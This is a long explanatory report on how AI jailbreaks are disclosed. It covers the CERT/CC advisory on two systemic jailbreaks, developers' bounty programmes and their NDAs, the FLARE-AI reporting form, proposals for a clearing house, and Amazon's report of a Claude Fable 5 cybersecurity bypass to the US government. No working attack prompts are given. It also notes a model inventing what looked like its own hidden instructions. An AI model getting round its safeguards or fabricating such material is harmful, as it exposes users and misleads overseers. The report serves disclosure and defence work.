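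The government could reduce the uncertainty with little effort by explaining what it considers lawful. The antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them for AI safety and cybersecurity "safe harbors", which are categories of conduct that the agencies promise not to challenge. The Mercatus Center asked for clearer guidance on safety testing and standards. In June Meserole asked for clarity about export controls as well as antitrust. The two can overlap, because giving controlled technology to a rival's foreign employee may count as an export even inside the United States.

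### The subscribers' suit and the request for a waiver

The question became a public dispute in September 2026. On the 12th, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing development so that safety measures could keep up. He expected an antitrust problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Officials wouldn't have to take part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but replied that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption".

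Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their main evidence is that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals on the day the essay appeared. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption.

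The subscribers who sued will have to prove an actual agreement, and it isn't obvious that four executives publicly approving of an idea amounts to one. More importantly for the Forum, the suit challenges a slowdown, which would affect what customers get for their money. Warning a rival about a bypass doesn't affect that, so a win for the subscribers would not necessarily endanger the Forum's channel, though it might make company lawyers more nervous about any meeting between competitors.

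Amodei and Altman can both be right if they have different kinds of cooperation in mind. Developers have shared bypasses through the Forum since 2025 without a waiver, which supports Altman. An agreement about the pace of development is much closer to what antitrust law forbids, so Amodei's caution seems sensible there. Clearer guidance from the antitrust agencies would be a middle course. The *Antitrust* page of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, discusses whether companies need such guidance or whether existing law already lets competitors cooperate on safety. A formal exemption looks unlikely. Huamani quotes Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, as saying "there is no world" in which he would agree to one for such powerful companies.

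### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have meanwhile been planning a standards body, a more ambitious project than a private channel. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a US-led body modeled on FINRA, the organization through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would vet the most advanced models before release and could slow the industry if necessary (Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). The three companies were already discussing a standards body before Amodei's essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, and OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15 (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)).

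Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead with the group without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, explains that they had wanted federal involvement, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The group, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its incident rules could eventually determine which bypasses a developer must report, which the Forum's voluntary agreement does not do.

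Without the government, the plan lacks an important part of the FINRA model, which is oversight by the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency that can overrule FINRA. Three competitors writing rules for their industry without such a supervisor would face more antitrust risk than six companies exchanging bypasses, particularly if the rules disadvantaged smaller rivals. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese-language summary of the plan by 李, reports that some people in the industry already fear this. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to face the first round of assessments, though they might later if their models became capable enough.

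The working group had not decided who could join, whether the body would run its own tests, or how it would divide work with CAISI, which already tests models for the government. The companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have started work.

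## How outsiders report a bypass that affects several developers

Only member companies can use the Frontier Model Forum's private channel, so an independent researcher who finds a bypass that works on several companies' models must either report it to each developer separately or ask a coordinator to contact them all.

### CERT/CC's advisory of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211), an advisory about two bypasses that worked on most of the popular chatbots with almost the same wording each time. The advisory lists eight services for the first bypass, which David Kuzsmar reported: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. It lists the same services except Meta AI for the second, which Jacob Liddle reported.

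CERT/CC considered the bypasses "of low severity on their own". They could produce instructions on subjects such as drugs, weapons, phishing emails and malicious code, but CERT/CC gave no evidence that the answers were accurate or hard to find elsewhere. It was more concerned that so many services shared the weakness, which made an attack more likely.

CERT/CC didn't notify every affected company at once. It notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on March 6, seven weeks before it published. It notified Meta on March 18 and X, which it listed as the company behind Grok, on April 8. X therefore had only 17 days before publication, and the advisory doesn't explain why. Microsoft doesn't appear in the record of notifications, even though its Copilot was on both lists.

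CERT/CC published only one reply, from DeepSeek. The example DeepSeek received apparently included what looked like the model's internal parameters and hidden instructions. DeepSeek answered that the model had made these up, so nothing had leaked. It called the finding "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. CERT/CC's record lists DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first bypass, although DeepSeek had more or less conceded that the bypass worked. The label suits a program with a faulty component better than a model that gives answers its developer doesn't want it to give.

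The CERT Coordination Center recorded that it had received no statement from any of the other six companies. Yet it also wrote that various affected vendors had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the bypasses. Some companies may have replied privately. Either way, the public can't tell which services changed or whether the changes worked.

Still, the advisory did two things that the Forum's channel could not have done. It reached DeepSeek and Mistral, which are not Forum members, and it became public even though most of the companies had given CERT/CC nothing to publish.

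### Bounties for biological threats

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some bypasses that outsiders report to them directly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both companies' bounties as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the published terms cover only bypasses that give help with biological threats. A bypass that worked only for chemical weapons would apparently earn nothing, however dangerous it was.

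Anthropic runs its bounty through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes, and describes the terms in *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Researchers apply, and those accepted sign an NDA and get free access to a copy of the latest model, with its classifiers in place, and a set of harmful biological questions. They look for a universal bypass that gets the model to answer the questions in detail. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new bypass, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are. It uses an internal rubric and makes the final decision itself.

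Participants may tell people that the programme exists and that they are in it. They must keep secret the bypasses, the questions, and anything they learn about the classifiers or the models under test.

OpenAI runs a similar bounty. In April 2026 it offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got GPT-5.5 to answer five biological questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. Participants had to sign an NDA which, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". In July, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private programme for GPT-5.6 and later models, and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and must still sign an NDA.

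In criticism published in August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave asked for, among other things, programmes that run all year instead of for a month or two. Both companies already had one for biological bypasses by then, but the critics' complaint about grading still applies. They argue that developers have a reason to mark down successful attacks because they like to boast of models that withstood outside testing, and that outsiders who cannot see the rubric cannot challenge the mark. OpenAI's five questions at least give participants a clear target, but OpenAI decides whether a partial success deserves anything.

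Both authors have experience with these channels and stand to gain from better ones. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, has found serious bypasses in several companies' models. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, including OpenAI, and for governments. They write that developers listen to them but, despite these connections, dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for a fix and don't promise to act. Getting a finding to the right team has required personal contacts, which most researchers don't have.

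### Reporting without signing anything

In January 2026, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page had a form for submitting universal bypasses for biological threats, with no mention of an application or an NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate the problem in Anthropic's case when they write that a researcher who is outside the bounties, or unwilling to sign an NDA, has nowhere safe to report a weapons bypass directly to a developer.

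Anthropic also accepts reports of bypasses by email, but its instructions are confusing. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, excludes adversarial testing of models but invites reports of bypasses at one address. As of May 2026, the rules of its public bug bounty also excluded bypasses and gave a different address for reporting them. A researcher could easily read either document and conclude that the company didn't want to hear about bypasses.

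The exclusions may also leave people who report a bypass without legal protection. In both documents, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and offers a safe harbor, which is a promise not to sue people who follow the rules. It is unclear whether either promise covers findings that the same document excludes. Most developers' usage policies forbid probing for harmful answers, so someone who reports a finding without a safe harbor may be admitting to a breach of contract.

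The most open channel is for cybersecurity. In July 2026, along with its draft severity scale, Anthropic launched a HackerOne programme for bypasses of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a bypass without signing an NDA. Finders may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they are explicitly free to report the same bypass to other companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and finders who want a reward from Anthropic must give up this freedom to share their findings.

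Anthropic is much more open about hacking than about biology. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this to outside pressure, because the company badly needed to show it had a credible process after the government's action against Fable 5. The timing fits, since Anthropic announced the programme shortly after it restored the model. But the subjects also differ in ways that would justify different rules, since security researchers expect to publish and a weapon recipe stays dangerous for longer than most software exploits. A better test of their explanation is whether Anthropic extends the open terms to less dangerous subjects that no government has complained about.

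### Developers that exclude bypasses

Google runs a reward programme for flaws in its AI products, but bypasses don't qualify. Google says that fixing them takes long-term work and that a reward programme is the wrong format for problems with a model's output. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that Google wants people to use the feedback buttons inside its products instead. Google argues that these reports include useful details, such as which model produced the answer and in what context.

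The programme accepts attacks that alter a victim's account, leak private data or extract a model's parameters, according to SecurityWeek. An outsider could therefore claim a reward for repeating the 2024 parameter attack on a Google model, but not for getting the same model to explain how to make a nerve agent. The distinction makes some sense if the programme is meant to protect Google and its users, since the nerve agent would threaten other people.

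Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback buttons. One lets the user mark an answer as unsafe, but Google doesn't acknowledge the report or offer a way to track it. Another leads to a form for illegal content, where Google warns that a submission doesn't guarantee any action. Neither has a place to describe the bypass itself rather than a particular answer. This is a serious gap, because a developer needs to know the method to block it for other questions.

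Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* describes a plan, under an earlier version of the programme, to give selected researchers grants to study bypasses and other excluded flaws. Such a grant can pay for good research, but it doesn't help someone who has already found a bypass and has no grant.

OpenAI once gave a reason much like Google's, writing in the 2024 version of its security bounty rules that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It has since softened its position slightly. When OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems in March, it excluded bypasses but said it might reward other flaws case by case if they led directly to user harm and had a discrete fix. It also pointed researchers to its private bounties, which pay people it has chosen for some bypasses.

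Meta also excludes bypasses, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. So does SpaceXAI, but in its contact details as of February 2026, the company, then called xAI, asked people to email bypasses to its AI safety team and to use its HackerOne bounty only for ordinary security flaws. It promises on its *Trust & Safety* page to "take every report seriously."

Barton-Cooper had sent his universal bypass to this address in October 2025. By August 2026, he had received only the automated reply. One unanswered email doesn't show how the company treats reports in general, and its engineers may have fixed the bypass without telling him. But a finder who hears nothing can't know whether it is safe to publish, or whether to contact somebody else.

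Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of this silence. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could help people sue it for negligence. The incentive is plausible, but silence would be a poor defence because the finder keeps a copy of the report, and a court might think worse of a company that ignored a detailed warning than of one that answered it.

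Finders can also sell a bypass to a third party. Mozilla's 0DIN programme buys flaws in any company's AI systems and, according to Longpre and colleagues, then coordinates with other organisations. 0DIN's *Program Scope* offers $15,000 for extracting a model's parameters and $500 to $1,000 for getting past its safeguards. OpenAI offers at least fifty times as much for a universal biological bypass, so the people most capable of finding one have little financial reason to choose the programme that covers every company.

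### How an NDA with one developer can leave the others unwarned

Suppose a researcher finds a bypass that gets both Claude and ChatGPT to help with biological weapons. If the researcher submits it to Anthropic's bounty, the terms forbid disclosing it to anyone outside the programme, including OpenAI, without Anthropic's consent. If the researcher goes to OpenAI's bounty first, the NDA covers both the prompt and the finding, so the researcher can't tell Anthropic without OpenAI's permission. A researcher who has joined both bounties could break one programme's agreement by reporting the bypass to the other.

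Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the legal position ambiguous, which seems right, and few researchers would want to go to court to settle it. In its policy for ordinary security flaws, Anthropic asks finders to send a separate report to every affected AI company and promises that it "will never attempt to restrict such disclosures". That promise may not cover participants in the bounty, because the policy excludes the testing of models, and a signed agreement about a specific programme would probably count for more than a general statement on a website.

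An outsider could avoid this problem by warning the other developers before signing, but the bounties discourage that. OpenAI promised its $25,000 for GPT-5.5 only to the first person to succeed, and Anthropic pays only for bypasses that are new to it, so every week spent contacting other companies increases the risk that somebody else will claim the money. Google also has no suitable channel for such a warning, and SpaceXAI may not answer.

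The agreements restrict the finder much more than the developer. Anthropic reserves the right to use, store, share and publish whatever participants submit, so it could pass a bypass to OpenAI and Google through the Forum on the day it arrived. Other developers may therefore still learn of a bypass covered by an NDA, but the first developer decides whether to tell them, and the finder can't check whether it did.

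Some skilled people refuse to sign NDAs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote one who wrote of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". The comment comes from Hacker News, a discussion site where users often complain, so it doesn't show how many researchers stay away. But the alternatives are worse than an NDA. A finder who won't sign may post the bypass on social media, and Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious finder may sell it.

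### The case for confidentiality

There are good arguments for the NDAs too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that finders shouldn't publish before the fix, though an ordinary embargo would prevent that. The argument for a permanent ban on publishing is that somebody could adapt a "resolved" bypass until it worked again. Permanent secrecy for the full prompt and answers is therefore easier to defend for a biological bypass than for a software flaw.

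The developer also gives participants confidential material. Anthropic's question set lists things the company doesn't want people to learn, and anyone who knew the questions could tune a bypass to pass the test without finding a general weakness. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes an earlier round in which the company let outsiders attack classifiers it had not yet released. It probably wouldn't have done so if they could publish what they learned. Without NDAs, outsiders might get to test only released products.

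These are strong reasons to keep a bypass from the public, but much weaker reasons to keep it from another developer's safety team, which already handles dangerous material and has a model to protect. Each extra recipient makes a leak somewhat more likely, but the other developer's users may already be at risk from anyone else who has found the same bypass.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower agreements along these lines. Participants would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but they could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They could also notify governments and any other developer whose models were affected. Anthropic and OpenAI would lose little by allowing warnings to other developers, because each would also receive warnings from participants in the other's bounty. There seems to be no safety reason to refuse this exception.

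### What FLARE-AI does

Even a finder who is free to tell everyone has many forms to fill in. Longpre and colleagues compared twelve reporting systems and found that OpenAI's security form had 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Only three of the twelve accepted anonymous reports. Many AI researchers didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, and even more hadn't heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC.

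Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source form that produces one report for many recipients. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it involves such images, the form directs the person to the proper authorities and ends there. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions follow. Someone reporting a bypass, for instance, would get questions about malicious users.

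A finished report can have up to about 30 entries, but only six are compulsory. The entries can cover the affected systems, the type of flaw, the likely harm and the policy it may violate. Developers told the team that they could not act on a model's name alone. They also needed its version, where in the world the person had used it, and whether the person had reached it through a website, a direct software connection or another company's product. Most existing forms collect only the name or leave the rest to an open text box. When a bypass works on several models, these details could save each developer from writing back to the finder.

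FLARE-AI doesn't store the report by default. The finder can download it and send it by hand, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, government agencies, coordinators and AI incident databases. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the models in the report and delivers it through software connections or official email addresses. The report is in a standard format that recipients' systems can read.

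CERT/CC is one possible recipient, and the natural one when a bypass affects many companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, feeds reports directly into CERT/CC's coordination process. Two of the paper's authors work for CERT, and several other organisations had also committed to connecting their systems. A report would then presumably be handled like the two bypasses of 2025, with notices to each developer, an embargo and an advisory.

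There is little evidence so far that this system works in practice. Security researchers used early prototypes to report real flaws they had already found, which shows that people can complete the form. Their comments led to clearer terms and an "unknown" option for questions they couldn't answer. Longpre and colleagues don't say how many reports the finished system has delivered or how many fixes resulted, and they leave its effect on the number and handling of reports to future research.

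FLARE-AI also can't change what a developer does with a report. A bypass that Google considers out of scope is still out of scope when it's reported through FLARE-AI, and a report emailed to SpaceXAI could get the same automated reply that Barton-Cooper's did. The system doesn't release anyone from an NDA either. It saves the finder effort, which may be enough to bring in reports that would otherwise have been posted on social media, but CERT/CC still has to persuade the companies to answer.

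### Advice from Britain, and a proposed clearing house

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI, which compared safeguard bypasses with software flaws, broadly support inviting the public to report bypasses. Infosecurity Magazine reported that they thought this could help keep safeguards effective after a model's release, attract more security researchers to the work and encourage responsible disclosure. Their advice covers programmes that pay for reports and those that only accept them.

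They recommend that a developer define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success, and that it look for weaknesses and deal with them itself before inviting outsiders. Reports should also be easy to track and reproduce, for example with a unique number for each one and tools for copying and sharing the conversation. The two biological bounties have a clear scope because each sets participants a defined group of questions. Google's feedback buttons do badly on tracking because they give the user no way to follow a report.

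The agencies also warned that sorting and managing reports could take a lot of work, and that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. Their main condition, as Rowe summarizes it in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, is that a developer needs mature security management and disclosure processes before starting a programme, or it may mishandle the bypasses people report. A badly run programme could do harm by gathering working bypasses in one place without fixing them.

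This caution partly supports companies that don't want to take public reports of every rude or silly answer a chatbot gives, but it does little to justify Google's complete exclusion. Google already pays outsiders for other AI flaws, so it has people who can assess reports. It could also limit a bounty to universal bypasses for weapons, as its two competitors have done.

The agencies did not specify how companies should work together on attacks that transfer between models. Separate bounties are poorly suited to bypasses that transfer, but not every universal bypass does. One can work on every kind of request and still affect only one company's model, so *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, was too sweeping when it argued in May that universal bypasses are "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs".

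Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would accept reports all year, check who the finders are, and grade each bypass on one public scale. It would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a time-limited embargo. When the embargo ended, the clearing house would help the finder publish, pay a bounty from a fund the developers contributed to, and release figures on how often people found bypasses and how long the fixes took. CERT/CC already does some of this, but in 2025 it notified the companies over about a month, and its advisory gave no information on which fixes worked.

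The plan depends on developers agreeing to fund a body that would publish unflattering figures about them and could overrule their view of how serious a bypass was. It would also create a security risk. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, which is partly why FLARE-AI keeps no copies. A clearing house that graded bypasses and helped developers share data for training classifiers would have to keep them, and a single break-in could expose working attacks on every major company's models.

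## Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5 and how it reached the government

Unlike outside researchers who rely on forms and bounties, Amazon's staff could contact Anthropic directly, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, could reach senior officials in Washington.

Most of the detail about the four days between Claude Fable 5's release and its withdrawal comes from anonymous sources: administration officials, people close to Anthropic and people familiar with Amazon. Each group describes its own side's conduct more favorably than the others do. The evidence on the record is more limited and consists mainly of Anthropic's public statements, a short statement from Amazon, a post on X by White House adviser David Sacks, and comments from Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report.

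### June 9 to 11: the release, the tests and Jassy's calls

The government knew before Tuesday, June 9, that Anthropic was about to release Fable 5. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told officials about the planned release several times and they had not objected. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported a later, stronger claim by Anthropic that the government had explicitly approved the release. It is unclear which version is right.

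Several sources said the government had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test case for a new executive order on AI, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The order was a week old when Fable 5 came out.

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 sometime between Tuesday and Thursday. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the fullest account of the week, says they found a bypass that they believed gave users information they could use in a cyberattack, and that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic". It doesn't give the hour of the notice or Anthropic's reply. Amazon would not confirm the testing to the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026), but Anthropic has since said publicly that Amazon researchers found the bypass.

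Anthropic therefore had at most two days' notice before Jassy raised the bypass with the government, no longer than CISA gives a software vendor just to acknowledge a report. Neither Amazon nor Anthropic has mentioned agreeing to an embargo.

It isn't clear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. Nolan cites a Politico report in which an unnamed source familiar with Amazon's discussions said the government had asked the company for feedback on the new model. If so, Jassy was responding to a customer's request when he gave his warning. But a request for feedback is not the same as a request to attack the safeguards, and it could have come before or after the tests.

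There are two accounts of how the warning reached the government on Thursday, June 11. In the first, which two people familiar with Amazon gave Herrera and Nolan, Jassy mentioned the bypass to White House officials on a call already scheduled to discuss something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because AI-powered cyberattacks might endanger the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He described the bypass, but also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

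Axios's sources described a more deliberate disclosure, in which Amazon called administration officials on Thursday night to share a report showing that its researchers had reached dangerous parts of the Mythos model. The two versions may refer to different conversations, since Jassy apparently had at least two that day. But the accidental version comes from Amazon's side, and Amazon had an interest in playing down its part once the order became controversial.

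A source told Reuters that Amazon CEO Andy Jassy was one of several technology leaders who raised concerns that week, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026). Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

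These claims are different, because a company can call the White House after hearing about a competitor's bypass, without having found one itself. None of the three outlets named the other companies. In its later account, Anthropic discusses only Amazon's report and denies that the technique exposed any abilities unique to Mythos. The calls probably happened, since more than one outlet reported them, but there is little reason to think that six companies had independently found a serious bypass.

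### Friday, June 12

By Friday the matter had reached the president. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal account that Jassy's warning led to a series of White House meetings with Donald Trump and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump then approved the restrictions.

The two sides disagree about when the government first contacted Anthropic. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours "early Friday" trying to persuade the company to withdraw its new model. A source at Anthropic said the government first called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a "national security threat" without further details.

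Anthropic had most of a working day to respond according to the official, but only an hour and a half according to the company. One possible explanation is that officials spoke to more junior staff in the morning and delivered the ultimatum at 1 p.m., but nobody has said so. Phone records would presumably settle the question.

They also disagree about how easy it was to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. An unnamed senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and unavailable. An unnamed source close to Anthropic denied that there was any retreat and said that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

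The 90 minutes would have run out at about 2:30 p.m., but the government did not act immediately, and the two sides kept arguing by telephone. Amodei told officials that the bypass was narrow and did not defeat the model's safeguards as a whole. Anthropic also argued that the bypass was fairly simple and that other available models would give the same results. Officials replied that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. During one call, Bessent told Amodei that he was making a bad decision, according to the Politico report that Nolan relays.

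Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter imposing export controls arrived just after 5 p.m., according to Herrera and Nolan, or at about 5:30, according to Axios. It required government approval before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic had cut off access to both models by 10 p.m., roughly a day after Jassy's conversation with Bessent.

### Did Anthropic refuse?

Sacks gave the government's side publicly on Saturday. Business Recorder notes that he had left his post as White House AI czar, a title some reports still gave him, and was now co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the bypass, that the administration had asked Amodei to "fix the jail-break or de-deploy the model", and that Amodei had refused. He said the government then issued the controls "reluctantly".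 Sacks accused Anthropic of putting continued sales of a consumer product ahead of safety, which the company had always called its top priority.

Unnamed officials were harsher on Anthropic. One told Fox Business that the company had shown "recklessness". Another told Axios that it had known a bypass was possible and released the model anyway. A source familiar with the administration's thinking summarized Anthropic's opening position as "no, we're not going to do anything, this is not a real issue".

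People close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix the bypass. They say the first call contained only a demand to withdraw the model within 90 minutes, with no technical details.

Anthropic does seem to have declined to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, as Sacks claimed. The deadline passed, the model stayed online until after the letter arrived, and the company argued in a statement that night that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. The evidence for Sacks's claim that Anthropic refused to repair the bypass is much weaker. It comes from Sacks and unnamed officials, it isn't clear that Sacks was on the calls, and Anthropic did later block the technique.

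The block took about two and a half weeks, so the choice Sacks describes was less generous than it sounds. Nobody could have trained and tested a proper fix in 90 minutes, so a company given until 2:30 p.m. to fix the model or withdraw it could in practice only withdraw it. Anthropic could have offered a compromise, such as suspending Fable 5's help with security work while it investigated, but it is not known whether anyone on either side suggested this. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access". That implies a temporary pause would have been enough, though this was an easy claim to make afterwards.

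Anthropic complained about missing details, but it probably worked out quickly which bypass the officials meant. It argued the same afternoon that the bypass was simple and that other models could do the same, which it could hardly have done if it knew nothing about the supposed threat. Amazon had already told Anthropic about the finding, and Anthropic said in its statement on Friday that it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique. It may still not have known why the officials considered the bypass a national security threat, or whether they had evidence beyond Amazon's report. The same statement said that the national security authorities had not identified their specific concerns.

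Both sides may be describing the same conversation accurately. An engineer who calls a bypass minor is giving a technical opinion about how urgent the repair is. An official who has just heard from the head of Amazon that the bypass is dangerous, and has no independent test to consult, could easily take that opinion as a refusal to fix the bypass. Moussouris, who has advised the US government on export controls, thought officials had misread the report because too few experts were advising them on how closely cyber defence resembles attack.

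In a statement given to several news organizations, Amazon's spokesperson said that because the company is a large cloud provider with public and private customers, "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks", and that it does not share the details. The wording suggests that the government approached Amazon, as Politico's source claimed, but the spokesperson did not say that this happened here. Amazon has not said publicly what, if anything, it asked the government to do.

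### Investor, host, partner and rival

Amazon develops AI models that compete with Claude for customers, so in that sense one developer was reporting a weakness in another's model. But Amazon and Anthropic have a financial stake in each other's success that is unusually large for competitors.

In mid-June Fortune (2026) put Amazon's investment in Anthropic at about $8 billion, with up to $25 billion more committed. GeekWire reported $13 billion since 2023, with plans for up to $20 billion more. Both totals are $33 billion, so the reports probably differ only in whether they count the latest $5 billion as paid. Fortune reported the week before Fable 5's release that the stake was worth roughly $74 billion on paper, according to an April filing. It also attributed more than half of Amazon's record profits in the latest quarter to Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's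 $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon may own no more than 12% of the company.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also sells access to Claude, so the shutdown removed Fable 5 from Amazon's own catalogue. Anthropic is itself an AWS customer. By October it had committed to spend at least $110 billion there through April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

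Amazon was one of the first 12 companies to receive Mythos, in April, through Project Glasswing. Its security staff therefore already had Anthropic's permission to use a Mythos model and didn't need a bypass to get help finding flaws. Amazon also supplies cloud services to public bodies, so officials have a reason to ask for its opinion and Amazon has a reason to answer.

Amazon is a competitor of Anthropic, but that description leaves out most of the relationship. Amazon also owns part of Anthropic and sells its models, and it found a fault in a new one. OpenAI would have been a clearer case of a competitor, because it stands to gain customers when Claude is unavailable and has no comparable investment in Anthropic to lose.

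Commercial sabotage is an unconvincing explanation, because a government ban on Anthropic's best models threatened the value of Amazon's stake just days after Anthropic had filed to go public. Amazon's departments have different interests, and some people there might still have welcomed trouble for a rival, but no evidence of this has emerged. Fortune asked why a company would "tattle" on a product it partly owns. Its charitable explanation was that Amazon was genuinely unnerved by what its researchers had seen.

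Some evidence supports that explanation. The two people familiar with Amazon said that Jassy had told Bessent he was concerned about every company's models, which makes it less likely that he meant to single out Anthropic. As a host, Amazon might also have worried about attacks on its cloud customers, but that is a guess, as is any account of what Jassy expected to happen. Herrera and Nolan think he almost certainly knew about the tension between Anthropic and the administration, but that doesn't show he expected an unprecedented export-control order the next day.

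One engineer told Herrera and Nolan that Amazon employees joked that the company had "snitched". Herrera and Nolan also report that Amazon then stepped back from the negotiations between Anthropic and the government. The companies' relationship seems to have survived. Amazon helped Anthropic review the report over the following two weeks, and by October its total investment in Anthropic had reached $18 billion, $5 billion more than GeekWire reported in June.

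### Did the report cause the order?

Amazon's report very likely played a part, given the sequence of events. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday, and the government had acted by Friday evening. Sacks named the bypass as the problem and said he hoped the government would lift the controls once Anthropic had fixed it. That would have been risky to say in public if the bypass had been only a pretext for punishing Anthropic, because a fix would have removed the pretext.

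But the administration had been considering export controls before anyone at Amazon tested Fable 5. The earlier dispute was about who could use Mythos. The government approved a list of 111 organizations that Anthropic wanted to add to Project Glasswing. Anthropic then disclosed that about 50 more had already received access. The administration began to review export controls during the several days Anthropic took to supply their names, according to a Washington Post report summarized in The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*.

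One of the additional organizations was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that WIRED identified the company as SK Telecom, the country's largest wireless carrier. SK Telecom denies any such ties. According to The Decoder, its parent group has large business interests in China and held a stake in China Unicom, a state-owned carrier, until 2009. Many large Korean companies do business in China, so this alone is a weak basis for suspicion, though officials may have had other information.

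Anthropic cut off SK Telecom's access soon after the government asked. The White House says it had threatened Anthropic with export controls, while a source close to the company told Axios that no such threat was needed. Either way, the administration had already considered using export controls against Anthropic, which would help explain how it produced an export-control order within a day of Jassy's call.

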